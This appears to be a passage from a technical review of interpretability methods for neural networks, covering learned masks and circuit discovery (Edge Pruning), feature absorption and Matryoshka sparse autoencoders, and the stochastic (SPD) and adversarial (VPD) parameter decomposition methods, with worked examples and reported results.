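The loss is the average error over random draws plus $\lambda$ times the sum of these probabilities. The penalty always gives $\log\alpha$ a gradient, while the error gives it one only when the gate is strictly between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is correct on average for the gate used in training, unlike the gradient from a straight-through estimator. The penalty does not depend on the size of whatever the gate multiplies, so it does not cause the shrinkage that an L1 penalty does.

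After training, researchers remove the noise and round each gate to 0 or 1. The rounded network is therefore not quite the one they trained, especially if many gates were still partly open.

### Masks that find a subnetwork

To test whether a language model represents grammar, researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, on its activations. A probe with a hidden layer may learn the task by itself, and its accuracy is then weak evidence about the model. In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) instead removed parts of the model. They froze the weights of the language model BERT, put hard-concrete gates on individual weights, neurons or whole weight matrices, and trained only the gates and a final classification layer. The sparsity penalty stayed at zero for the first quarter of training and rose gradually over the next half.

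Subnetwork probing with gates on neurons reached 86.9% on dependency parsing (working out which word each word depends on grammatically), compared with 76.7% for a probe with one hidden layer. When Cao and colleagues replaced all of BERT's weights with random ones, subnetwork probing fell to 39.8% and the probe to 42.8%. At recognising names, subnetwork probing again did better than the probe on the trained model (87.9% against 84.8%) and much worse on the random one (30.8% against 53.3%). One would want these results from a method that finds abilities in a model without adding them.

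Part-of-speech tagging fit this pattern less well. Subnetworks of the fully random model reached 71.5%, slightly more than the probe's 69.2%. Choosing which weights to keep is a form of learning, and Cao and colleagues cite earlier work that taught an image classifier new tasks just by masking its weights. An accurate subnetwork is therefore not enough to show that the original model performs the task.

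*Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) still uses this method with the same gate and stretch, then rounds the masks at a threshold.

### Edge Pruning

Gates on neurons or attention heads show which parts a task needs, but not how those parts are connected. A circuit is a subgraph of the model meant to account for the model's behaviour on one task. The graph has an edge from component $j$ to component $i$ if $i$ reads the output of $j$. In 2024, the two main automated methods for choosing edges were ACDC, which tries removing them one at a time, and EAP, which estimates the importance of every edge at once from gradients. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, trained a hard-concrete gate for each edge instead.

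For every prompt, Edge Pruning also needs a corrupted version that calls for a different answer, such as the same sentence with other names. If $y_j$ is a component's output on the real prompt and $\tilde y_j$ its output on the corrupted one, component $i$ computes

$$y_i = f_i\Big(\sum_{j<i} \big[z_{ji}\,y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\,\tilde y_j\big]\Big)$$

If a head outputs 4 on the real prompt and 1 on the corrupted one, an open gate passes on 4, a shut gate passes on 1, and a half-open gate passes on 2.5. Each component receives its own mixture, so the model has to store all earlier outputs separately instead of adding them together in the residual stream. This takes more memory than pruning whole components.

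The loss is the KL divergence from the full model's output plus a term that pushes the share of removed edges, $s$, towards a target $t$:

$$\lambda_1(t - s) + \lambda_2(t - s)^2$$

Training also adjusts $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, but in the direction that increases the loss, so the penalty grows as long as the sparsity target is missed. The target starts at zero and rises gradually. Bhaskar and colleagues had trouble reaching high sparsity with edge gates alone, so they added a gate on each component's output. Closing that gate removes all of the component's outgoing edges together.

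The comparison of the methods used GPT-2 on the "Mary and John" task, with 30 sentence templates. Every circuit in the table leaves out 96.6% of the edges.

| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | not run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

Guessing between the two names would give a KL divergence of about 0.69, so the ACDC circuit was worse than guessing. At higher sparsity, Edge Pruning found a circuit that was as faithful as an ACDC circuit but had 2.65 times fewer edges. The advantage was much smaller on easier tasks, such as a version with only one template. Edge Pruning also recovered the exact circuits in two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, a cleaner but far easier test.

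Bhaskar and colleagues then applied the method to CodeLlama-13B, a coding model from 2023 with 3.9 million edges. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "(True and False) or True". When the prompt gave instructions but no examples, a circuit of 1,041 edges scored 79.25%, compared with 82% for the full model. When the prompt included three worked examples, a circuit of 1,464 edges scored 87.25%, compared with 89.25% for the full model. Although the accuracies were close, each circuit gave a different answer from the full model about 10% of the time.

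The two circuits shared 653 edges, which suggests that the model solves the task partly in the same way under both prompts. Each run took around 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs. A graph with more than 1,000 edges is still hard to read, and Bhaskar and colleagues interpreted only a small region of one.

### Later mask methods

Research since 2024 has varied what the gates control and what the loss rewards. DiscoGP, described in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026), learns masks over both weights and edges. Its loss also requires the rest of the model to perform badly without the circuit, so the circuit must include any parts that could do the task by themselves. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) returns to gating components, at several levels of detail, because edge methods need too much computation on large models.

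A mask can be learned without random draws. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) gives each node a trainable number between −1 and 1 and applies a hard step to that number to decide whether to keep the node. The training loss adds the number of kept nodes to the task loss. At every loss level tested, this method found much smaller circuits than ranking nodes by gradient-based importance did. The models were trained with sparse weights, so the advantage may not carry over to ordinary models.

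According to *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), learned masks tend to outperform heuristic methods, and DiscoGP has the best reported results. Gradient estimates that take little compute can still be useful, because a circuit depends on the ranking of edges, not their exact scores. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses this to explain why EAP recovers circuits better than ACDC, even though EAP's scores only loosely match the measured effects of patching. Learned masks can also need a lot of memory. In *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, one mask-based method became impractical as models grew.

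### What a single mask leaves untested

A trained mask is the same for every prompt in the task. Suppose an edge matters on only 1% of prompts, and removing it raises the KL divergence on those prompts by 2 nats. The average increase over all prompts is 0.02 nats, so training removes the edge if the penalty for keeping it is greater than 0.02. If training keeps the edge, the mask doesn't show which prompts it matters on.

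Different masks can also pass the same test. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning from 12 random starting points on each of three GPT-2 tasks. The circuits were almost equally sparse and faithful, but most pairs had only 50% to 70% of their combined edges in common. For circuits of equal size, that means each shares roughly 67% to 82% of its edges with the other. Redundancy probably explains part of this. When either of two components can produce the output alone, a sparsity penalty favours keeping just one, and the starting point may decide which. Consistent with this, *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) reports that trained masks recover far more edges whose effects add up than edges that work through AND or OR combinations.

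Another weakness is that the gates become less random as training settles, because most move away from $\log\alpha = 0$. By the gate's formula, a gate at 6 or −6 takes its final value exactly in 98.8% of draws, so only about 12 of 1,000 such gates differ from the final pattern at a time. Late in training, the loss is therefore computed on the final circuit and its close neighbours but on hardly any other combination.

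A circuit can look faithful because the parts it excludes cancel. If one excluded edge adds 5 to some quantity and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone shifts the quantity by 5. Training rarely tests removing just one, because with both gates at −6, exactly one is at least partly open in only 2.4% of draws. Stochastic ablation samples a much wider range of masks, and the causal importances set the limits separately for each input.

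### Feature splitting and feature absorption

The sparsity objective itself causes a different problem in SAEs. As a dictionary grows, a broad latent often splits into narrower ones. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE on Gemma-2-2B with one latent for tokens starting with a capital "L" and another for those starting with a lowercase "l". This kind of feature splitting can be harmless, because the two latents are easy to find and together cover the whole concept.

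Feature absorption is harder to notice because the general latent remains and seems to have a clear meaning. However, it does not fire where a more specific latent has taken over its content. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a latent that fires on every token starting with E except "elephant".

The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the model represents "starts with E" and "elephant" by perpendicular unit vectors $e$ and $p$, respectively. The activation on "elephant" is then $e + p$.

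| On the token "elephant" | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents | E latent and elephant latent | elephant latent only |
| Elephant latent's direction | $p$ | $e + p$ |
| Squared error | 0 | 0 |
| L0 | 2 | 1 |
| L1, weighted by decoder length | 2 | 1.41 |

Absorption doesn't increase reconstruction error, and it lowers both penalties. The encoder can easily produce the exception. If the E latent's encoder direction is $e - p$, its activation is 1 on "eagle" but $1 - 1 = 0$ on "elephant".

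Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four synthetic features. An L1 SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific feature's latent.

Chanin and colleagues also traced a case in Gemma-2-2B where one latent fired on most tokens starting with S but not on "short", which had its own latent. The "short" latent's decoder direction was only slightly aligned with the "starts with S" direction, but the latent fired so strongly that it wrote about as much of that direction as the general latent normally did. Removing the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's ability to name the word's first letter. When they first took the "starts with S" part out of the latent, removing the remainder had no significant effect. The "starts with S" information had therefore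 moved into the "short" latent.

Every SAE they tested had some absorption, and it was more common in sparser and wider SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the general latent doesn't activate at all and a single other latent dominates. These missed activations would be a serious problem for someone using a latent to detect deception or bias, since they can't be seen in the examples that activate the latent most.

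### Matryoshka SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, puts its latents in a fixed order and has to reconstruct the activation from several shortened versions of the dictionary. If $\hat h_m$ is the reconstruction from only the first $m$ latents, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|h - \hat h_m\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The second term is the auxiliary loss that revives dead latents. The set $\mathcal{M}$ always includes the full dictionary length. In the random version, each training step draws the other prefix lengths from a distribution that favours short ones.

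Suppose the E latent comes early in the order, the elephant latent comes later, and a prefix ends between them. Without absorption, the short reconstruction of "elephant" is $e$, which misses $p$ and has a squared error of 1. With absorption, the E latent is inactive and the short reconstruction misses both $e$ and $p$, so the error is 2. The full dictionary has no error in either case. Absorption still uses one fewer active latent, but it now adds 1 to the loss whenever a prefix ends between the two latents.

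If the elephant latent came before the general one, a prefix ending between them would favour absorption, because a single latent writing $e + p$ would reconstruct "elephant" completely. But training tends to put general latents first, because they reduce the error on more inputs and early latents take part in more of the reconstructions.

Bussmann and colleagues tested random prefixes on synthetic data with 20 features arranged in a tree. In an ordinary SAE, the latents for parent features switched off when their child features were active. In the Matryoshka SAE, the parent latents stayed on, and the learned directions matched the true features with only small errors. On a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 1,000 latents had a latent for female words that did not activate on the names "Lily" and "Sue". A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had a general latent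 for female words without these gaps, as well as separate latents for the two names.

Their main experiment, on Gemma-2-2B, used a dictionary of 65,536 latents with fixed prefixes ending at 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. In a separate comparison with smaller dictionaries, random prefixes did about as well as fixed ones or slightly worse. With fixed prefixes, no prefix ever separates two latents in the same block, so training still rewards absorption between them. The table compares the SAE from the main experiment with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE at an L0 of 40.

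| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

The loss in explained variance is expected if absorption uses a limited number of active latents efficiently. At higher L0, patching in either the Matryoshka SAE or the BatchTopK SAE did similarly little damage to the model's predictions. The Matryoshka SAE took about 50% longer to train.

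Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption got worse as dictionaries grew in all seven designs they tested, but only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. At an L0 below 100, Matryoshka SAEs recovered less of the model's loss than BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU and gated SAEs did.

The number and weighting of the prefixes control this trade-off. Bussmann and colleagues found that using three nested dictionaries instead of five, or giving the larger ones more weight, preserved the model's predictions better but increased absorption. Using ten reduced absorption slightly further but made predictions and automated interpretability scores significantly worse. Some benchmark scores are noisy, so small differences between these variants may mean little, but the drop in absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 is hard to attribute to noise. That drop was measured only on first letters, which are unusually easy to label.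 It is harder to check whether general latents for less clear-cut concepts are equally complete, because the measure requires a reliable list of the tokens on which each latent should fire.

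## Stochastic ablation of weight components

Hard-concrete gates select among parts that a model already has, usually with one setting for a whole task. A weight decomposition also has to learn the parts and determine which ones are necessary for each input. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) does both by removing a random amount of each part it predicts is unnecessary and penalising any change in the model's output. Much of its design addresses problems with an earlier method, which chose the parts with a top-k rule.

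### Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the earlier method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). It treats all of a network's weights as one long vector $\theta$ and writes this vector as a sum of components:

$$\theta \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} P_c$$

Every component $P_c$ has as many entries as $\theta$, so it can have any rank and include weights from any layer. A fact such as "the sky is blue" could then be a single component even if the network stores it across several layers.

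For each input, APD first runs the target model and estimates how much every component matters to the output. Measuring this exactly would mean removing the components in every possible combination, so APD uses gradients to calculate an attribution:

$$A_c(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{o=1}^{d}\Big(\sum_i \frac{\partial f_o(x)}{\partial \theta_i}\,P_{c,i}\Big)^2}$$

The gradient is the rate at which output $o$ changes with weight $i$, and $P_{c,i}$ is component $c$'s share of that weight. The inner sum therefore estimates how much the output would change if the component were removed, assuming the output is linear in the weights. $A_c$ is the typical size of this change over all $d$ outputs.

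APD then runs a second forward pass with only the most strongly attributed components. It selects these across the whole batch, as BatchTopK does for activations, and a loss trains them to reproduce the target model's output. Different computations can produce the same output, so Braun and colleagues sometimes also required the second pass to match some of the model's hidden activations. Another loss trains the components to sum to $\theta$. A final loss penalises the singular values of the active components, which measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its independent directions. Pushing most of these values to zero gives the components low rank.

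APD needs a lot of memory because each component takes up as much memory as the whole network. Its results also depend heavily on $k$, the number of components used in the second pass, and the right value isn't known in advance for a real model. If $k$ is larger than the number of mechanisms an input uses, APD spreads one mechanism over several components. Braun and colleagues often had to tune the settings extensively before APD found the correct decomposition, even in toy models.

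Gradient attributions can also be badly wrong. Suppose an output equals a weight, capped at 1, and a single component supplies the weight's entire value of 3. A small change in the weight leaves the output at 1, so the gradient and the attribution are both zero, even though removing the component would lower the output to 0. A similar error occurs in attention layers when one attention score is far above the rest. These errors also distort training, because the wrong components enter the second pass and learn the missing component's function.

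### Removing unimportant components in every combination

The second forward pass tests only one way of removing the unneeded components, which is to remove them all. Braun and colleagues show with a thought experiment why this isn't enough. Suppose the target model can do nine tasks. Train nine separate expert networks of the same shape, one for each task, without looking at how the target model works. Use their weights as the first nine components, and let the tenth be whatever is left:

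$$P_{10} = \theta - \sum_{c=1}^{9} P_c$$

The ten components add up exactly to the target model's weights, and a single component is sufficient for each task. But they show nothing about how the target model does any of the tasks.

Braun and colleagues therefore define a stricter condition. If a component is unimportant on an input, it must be possible to remove it wholly or partly, together with any selection of the other unimportant components, without changing the output. Let $g_c$ be the causal importance of component $c$, from 0 to 1, and $m_c$ a mask that multiplies it. The condition is then

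$$f\Big(x \,\Big|\, \sum_c m_c P_c\Big) \approx f(x \mid \theta) \qquad \text{for all masks with } g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

The expert networks fail this test. On the first task, the first expert is enough by itself, and adding all the other components restores the target model. But adding only half of the second expert gives a mixture of unrelated weights, which will almost certainly produce a different output.

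The condition also requires that if either of two components can produce the output alone, at least one must count as important, because otherwise the masks could remove both. A component can therefore be important even when the network could produce the same output using another component instead.

With 100 unimportant components, there are about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ ways to remove some and keep the others, without counting partial removal. APD does not train on these combinations. Braun and colleagues tested some of them afterwards in a toy model by removing random halves of the components while keeping those that the input needed. This caused only a small error on most inputs, but some components also held part of a second mechanism, and removing them caused a larger error whenever the input used that mechanism.

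### Rank-one subcomponents and their importances

SPD turns this condition into the training objective. Bushnaq and colleagues first reduced memory use by replacing full-size components with rank-one subcomponents $u_c v_c^{\top}$, each belonging to a single weight matrix. A rank-one piece of a matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns takes 3,840 numbers to store, while the full matrix takes 2.4 million. The decomposed matrices in the first section's language model contain about 28 million weights. Their 38,912 subcomponents take fewer than 150 million numbers in total, whereas the same number of full-size components would take about 1.1 trillion.

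SPD also drops the gradient attributions and the choice of $k$. A small neural network for each subcomponent predicts its causal importance instead. The input to this network is the subcomponent's inner activation, $h_c = v_c \cdot a$, where $a$ is the activation vector entering the weight matrix. This one number passes through a hidden layer, of 16 neurons in most of the experiments, and then through a hard sigmoid, which leaves values between 0 and 1 unchanged and clips the rest:

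$$g_c = \min\big(1, \max(0, \gamma_c(h_c))\big)$$

Here $\gamma_c$ is the small network before clipping. Its hidden layer lets it learn more than a threshold. For example, it can mark a subcomponent as important when the inner activation is strongly positive or strongly negative, but not in between.

A network that takes only one number as input may lack the information to predict whether a subcomponent matters, since that can depend on the activity of other subcomponents or on whether later layers use its output. Bushnaq and colleagues chose this form because it takes little compute and worked on toy models, but they expected larger models to need a predictor with more input.

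### The masks and the four losses

The importance sets the lowest value that a mask may take, and a random number $r$, drawn evenly from 0 to 1, decides where between that value and 1 the mask falls:

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c$$

| Importance | $r = 0$ | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $g = 0$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $g = 0.2$ | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| $g = 1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An unimportant subcomponent can end up anywhere between fully removed and intact, while a fully important one always stays intact. The mask $m$ also varies smoothly with the importance $g$. When $g$ rises by 0.1, $m$ rises by $0.1 \times (1 - r)$. Gradients from the output can therefore reach the importance network without passing through a hard threshold.

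The loss has four terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l}\Big\|W^l - \sum_c u^l_c v_c^{l\top}\Big\|^2 + \beta_1\,D_{\text{all}} + \beta_2\,D_{\text{one}} + \beta_3 \sum_{l,c} |g^l_c|^p$$

The first term is the faithfulness loss, averaged over all $N$ weights. It trains the subcomponents of each matrix $l$ to add up to the target model's weights, and penalises different weights even if they produce the same behaviour. $D_{\text{all}}$ is the difference between the target model's output and the output with masks on every matrix at once. This signal is noisy because the masks randomise the whole network. $D_{\text{one}}$ is the average difference in the final output when masks apply to only one matrix at a time. The last term penalises the importances, because the importance networks could otherwise output 1 for everything.

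Bushnaq and colleagues set $p$ to 1 or 2 in their experiments. In an SAE, a penalty with $p = 2$ would reward splitting one latent into many weaker copies, because two activations of 0.5 have a lower sum of squares than one activation of 1. In SPD, splitting a needed subcomponent in two roughly doubles its penalty, because the model needs both halves and each has an importance of about 1.

One training step proceeds as follows:

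1. Run the target model on a batch of inputs. Save its outputs and the activation vector entering each weight matrix.
2. Compute the inner activation of every subcomponent on every input, and use the importance networks to turn these into importances.
3. Draw a random $r$ for every subcomponent on every input, and calculate the masks.
4. Rebuild each weight matrix as $\sum_c m_c u_c v_c^{\top}$, run the network with these matrices, and compare its outputs with the saved ones.
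5. Repeat the comparison once for each matrix, with masks on that matrix and all other masks set to 1.
6. Add up the four losses and use the gradient to update the vectors $u_c$ and $v_c$ and the importance networks. The target model stays fixed.

After training, the random numbers are no longer necessary. The importances show which subcomponents the model needs on a given input, and the number of importances above zero is the L0.

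### Why the masks are random

Using $g$ itself as the mask would be simpler, but it would miss cases such as a pair of subcomponents that cancel each other. The network would run with exactly the subcomponents it supposedly needs, much as a TopK SAE runs with its surviving latents.

Suppose that on some input one subcomponent adds 4 to the output and another subtracts 4. If $g$ is the mask and both importances are 0, removing both leaves the output unchanged, so the reconstruction is perfect and the penalty is zero. But the target model does use both subcomponents on this input, and removing only one would shift its output by 4.

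With random masks, two importances of 0 give independent masks $r_1$ and $r_2$, and the output shifts by $4r_1 - 4r_2$. The expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(4r_1 - 4r_2)^2\big] = 16\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r_1 - r_2)^2\big] = \frac{16}{6} \approx 2.67$$

If both importances rise to $g$, the error falls to $2.67(1-g)^2$. With $p = 1$ and a penalty weight of 0.1, the best value is $g = 0.96$, so training marks both subcomponents as important. Raising only one importance to 1 would leave an expected error of 5.33, because the other mask would still vary. Training could instead change the subcomponents so that they no longer cancel.

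Using $g$ as the mask would also let the importance networks compute the answer in place of the target model. For example, if one subcomponent always writes "yes" and another always writes "no", the importance networks could produce perfect answers by switching on the right one for each question, without the target model's own method of choosing. Random masks prevent this because the wrong answer's subcomponent would often be partly on. The masks can all be close to 1, and then the importances hardly affect the output and the weights have to produce it on their own.

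A random mask also lets training correct a subcomponent with an importance of 0. If the mask were $g$, that subcomponent would be switched off completely, and its vectors would receive no gradient from the output. An SAE latent dies this way when it stops reaching the top $k$. With a random mask, the subcomponent is on at half strength on average, so its vectors still receive a gradient.

### Why the weights do not shrink

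An L1 penalty makes activations too small because it acts on the same numbers used to reconstruct the activation vector. SPD's penalty instead acts on the importances, which only set the lower limit of the masks.

If a subcomponent contributes 3 to the output and has importance $g$, the random masks cause an expected squared error of $9(1-g)^2/3 = 3(1-g)^2$. With $p = 1$ and a penalty weight of 0.6, the sum of error and penalty is lowest at $g = 0.9$. The penalty lowers the importance from 1 to 0.9, but the faithfulness loss still keeps the contribution at 3. The lower importance only means that the mask may remove up to 10% of the subcomponent. For a contribution of 0.4, the best importance is 0, so SPD treats the subcomponent as unneeded without changing its size.

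In APD, by contrast, the penalty on singular values shrinks the components themselves. They then no longer add up to the target model's weights unless other components compensate, so the penalty conflicts with the loss that trains the components to sum to those weights. SPD doesn't need that penalty because its subcomponents have rank one from the start.

### One random draw per step

The condition covers infinitely many masks, but each training step draws only one set per input. For the cancelling pair, a single draw can give a squared error between 0 and 16. The gradient from one draw is noisy but correct on average, and each step uses a new draw. In the smallest toy models, Bushnaq and colleagues trained for 40,000 steps on batches of 4,096 inputs, or about 164 million sets of masks. When they later decomposed a language model for *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they found that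 extra draws per step made little difference to training.

Sampling more masks gives a better estimate of the average error, but that average can be low even when a few masks cause large errors. The later method therefore searches for the masks that cause the largest errors.

Masking one matrix at a time takes more compute than masking them all at once, because every matrix needs its own forward pass. For their language model, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced $D_{\text{all}}$ and $D_{\text{one}}$ with a single loss that masks a random subset of the matrices. The subset can contain anywhere from one matrix to all of them, so a single pass per step covers a wider variety of cases.

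### Leaky sigmoids and negative masks

The hard sigmoid is flat below 0 and above 1, so an importance network whose output leaves that range would stop learning. Bushnaq and colleagues originally avoided this with two leaky versions, one in the penalty with a slope of 0.01 above 1 and one in the masks with a slope of 0.01 below 0.

The leak below 0 made some masks negative. If an importance network outputs $-5$, the leaky importance is $-0.05$, and a draw of $r = 0$ gives a mask of $-0.05$. The subcomponent then contributes 5% of its usual effect with the opposite sign. This seemed harmless because a subcomponent that makes no difference should still make none when slightly reversed.

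Allowing negative masks made training unstable. In one toy model with a high importance penalty, SPD had split a matrix of rank 50 into about 100 subcomponents. In later work, Bushnaq and colleagues report that this false splitting largely disappeared once they ruled out negative masks. They now clip the importance at 0 in the forward pass and use a straight-through estimator with a slope of 0.01 in the backward pass. Below zero, the estimator passes on only gradients that would raise the importance, so a subcomponent can come back into use but its raw score cannot drift further down.

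### What SPD recovered in toy models

Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on small networks whose mechanisms they mostly knew in advance. The simplest was the toy model of superposition from the first section, which compresses features into fewer dimensions and then reconstructs them. Each column of its weight matrix $W$ corresponds to one feature and is used only when that feature is present, so the correct decomposition has one rank-one piece per column.

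The table shows how closely the learned pieces match the true columns. The first number is the average cosine between each column and its best match, and the second is the ratio of their lengths. Both should be 1.

| Toy model | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998, 0.893 | 1.000, 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996, 0.935 | 1.000, 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with an identity matrix | not recovered | 1.000, 0.992 |
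| 40 in 10, with an identity matrix | not recovered | 1.000, 1.031 |

APD found the right directions in the first two models, but its components were 6% to 11% too short. SPD removed nearly all of this shrinkage. In the smallest model, it started with 20 subcomponents, used five, and reduced the other 15 to almost nothing.

The models in the last two rows have an extra identity matrix in the middle, which passes its input on unchanged. They test for feature splitting, because a transcoder could describe such a matrix with more and more latents, each for a narrower kind of input. SPD used two subcomponents for the two-dimensional identity matrix, the fewest that can add up to it.

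The pentagon arrangement of the five features shows why a finer division fails. If $w_1$ to $w_5$ are unit vectors pointing to the corners, the five rank-one matrices $\tfrac25 w_i w_i^{\top}$ add up to the identity. When feature 1 is active, the first matrix turns the input $w_1$ into only $0.4\,w_1$, and the missing 60% has to come from the others. Splitting the matrix by feature would therefore leave several pieces important on every input.

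A harder test used a network with 50 neurons that approximates the function $x + \text{ReLU}(x)$ for each of 100 separate inputs. With fewer neurons than functions, the network uses several neurons to compute each function. SPD divided the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 subcomponents, one for each function. It divided the matrix leading out of them into 50, nearly all of which were important regardless of the input. Bushnaq and colleagues interpret these 50 as one mechanism of rank 50 that carries the neurons' results back to the rest of the network. APD had instead found 100 components in the outgoing matrix, roughly one per function.

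They attribute APD's answer to a poor choice of $k$. That is plausible, but they did not know beforehand which answer was right. They prefer SPD's version because its reconstruction was cleaner, because its subcomponents did not mix functions as some of APD's did, and because of theoretical work that was still unpublished. SPD also started with exactly 100 subcomponents per matrix in this model, so finding 100 in the incoming matrix is weak evidence that it can determine the number by itself.

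Networks with the neurons spread over several layers provide better evidence on this point. SPD started with 400 subcomponents per matrix in a two-layer version and 500 in a three-layer version. It ended with one mechanism per function in both, 100 in the first and 102 in the second, and each mechanism spanned all the layers. APD had handled two layers, with more errors than in the one-layer model, but struggled with three. SPD's results for these deeper networks still varied with the random initialisation. In the two-layer version, the learned weights were also slightly too large, and Bushnaq and colleagues could not explain why.

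In SPD, the penalty weight $\beta_3$ still affects how many subcomponents are active. If it is too low, many subcomponents are important for a single function. If it is too high, the importances fall well below 1 even for needed subcomponents, and the reconstruction gets worse. Bushnaq and colleagues found that $\beta_3$ needs much less precise tuning than $k$. They suggest checking that at least some of the importances equal 1 on most inputs.

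SPD only finds rank-one pieces of single matrices, so the pieces still have to be grouped into whole mechanisms. Braun and colleagues had proposed a rule for this based on description length. If two pieces are nearly always active together, listing them as one component takes one label instead of two each time. The 50 pieces of the outgoing matrix would need one label instead of 50. In the toy models, the groups were obvious, so Bushnaq and colleagues did not need an algorithm to find them.

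### Small transformers

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, November 2025) extended SPD to networks that process text. The original importance networks are poorly suited to text because they look at one position at a time. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the second "bank" matters more for predicting what follows "manager". But if both occurrences of "bank" have the same activation vector at some layer, each subcomponent there gets the same importance for both.

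Christensen and Smith therefore put a small, single-head attention layer in front of the importance networks. It lets each position gather information from the others before the networks compute importances. It also uses learned position encodings, so identical words in different places can receive different importances. The layer slowed training on texts of 1,024 tokens from 9 or 10 steps per second to about 6.

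They also added a reconstruction loss in which the masks equal the importances, with no randomness. This loss alone would allow the cancelling pair, but they use it alongside the random masks, and it helps training converge.

The new importance function was tested on an induction head, an attention circuit that continues a repeated pattern. In each sequence of 64 tokens, a special marker appears once at a random place and again at the end, and the model has to predict the token that followed the first marker. The target model was a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer, which can solve the task in two steps. In the first layer, the token after the first marker attends to the marker and records that it came right after it. In the second layer, the final marker attends to that token and copies the token's identity.

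SPD recovered this circuit. The query and key matrices of both layers and the value matrix of the first each needed only one subcomponent, which was active almost entirely at the expected positions. The second layer's value matrix used 11 in total and about five at a time, probably because it has to distinguish 128 possible tokens. To check what the first key subcomponent does, Christensen and Smith removed the position information from the token that should attend to the first marker. Its attention to the marker fell from 1.0 to 0.09, as expected if the circuit finds the marker by position.

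The decomposed model's outputs were nearly identical to the original's, but its attention patterns matched less closely in the first layer. They differed from the original's by a KL divergence of 0.385 there, compared with 0.002 in the second layer. The loss counted only the final prediction, so the difference may lie at positions that don't affect that prediction.

The second experiment decomposed GPT-2-small using only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". For this experiment, Christensen and Smith list a simpler importance function without attention, which takes the whole activation vector at each position as input.

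When SPD is trained on only two sentences, most of the model's weights are irrelevant to the data, so training can use them to build a new shortcut. For example, a few subcomponents in the last layer could produce "golf" directly, and everything before them would then count as unimportant. The result would be very sparse but would not show how GPT-2 itself produces the word. Christensen and Smith had often seen a layer near the end take over too much of the computation in this way.

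They address this with a partial reconstruction loss, which replaces a random selection of layers with their masked versions and keeps the target model's original weights in the rest. A shortcut in the last layer then fails whenever that layer keeps its original weights, and when the layer is masked, the shortcut can be incompatible with the original layers around it. They weighted this loss 100 times as heavily as the ordinary reconstruction losses.

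Across both sentences, 96 subcomponents were active. In the first MLP layer, two were active only on parts of Kobe Bryant's name, and one only on "Woods". Christensen and Smith then removed the corresponding directions from GPT-2's original weights. Removing one athlete's directions sharply reduced the probability of the correct sport for that athlete, but had much less effect on the other athlete or on 100 unrelated facts. For Kobe Bryant, they had to remove the directions for both parts of his name to get the full effect.

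They suggest that the model may store the two facts here. The evidence also fits a simpler explanation, in which the first layer recognises the athletes' names and a later layer supplies the sport. Preventing that recognition would lower the probability of the sport just as much. After the edit, the model could still answer "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, but that question doesn't require it to read his name.

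The count of 96 also understates how much of the model is used, because an attention head with no active query or key subcomponents still attends equally to every position. Christensen and Smith therefore did not compare their count with those of pruning methods. They also did not test whether deliberately chosen masks, rather than random ones, could break either decomposition.

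## Adversarial ablation of weight components

Training with random masks keeps the average error low, but a few masks can still cause very large errors. Bushnaq and colleagues encountered this problem when they tried to apply SPD to language models. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they then introduced adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), which searches for the most damaging masks during training.

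### What random masks miss

Suppose 1,200 subcomponents all have an importance of 0 on some input. Half of them each add 0.01 to an output and the other half each subtract 0.01, so together they have no effect. SPD multiplies each one by a random number between 0 and 1, which shifts the output by a random amount with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{1200 \times \frac{0.01^2}{12}} = 0.1$$

Removing only the 600 positive components shifts the output by 6, or 60 standard deviations. Random draws will effectively never produce this mask, since even a shift of 0.5 would occur only about once in 1.7 million draws. The cancelling pair in the previous section was easy to catch because two random mask values often differ enough to break the cancellation. With 1,200 values, the differences almost always nearly average out.

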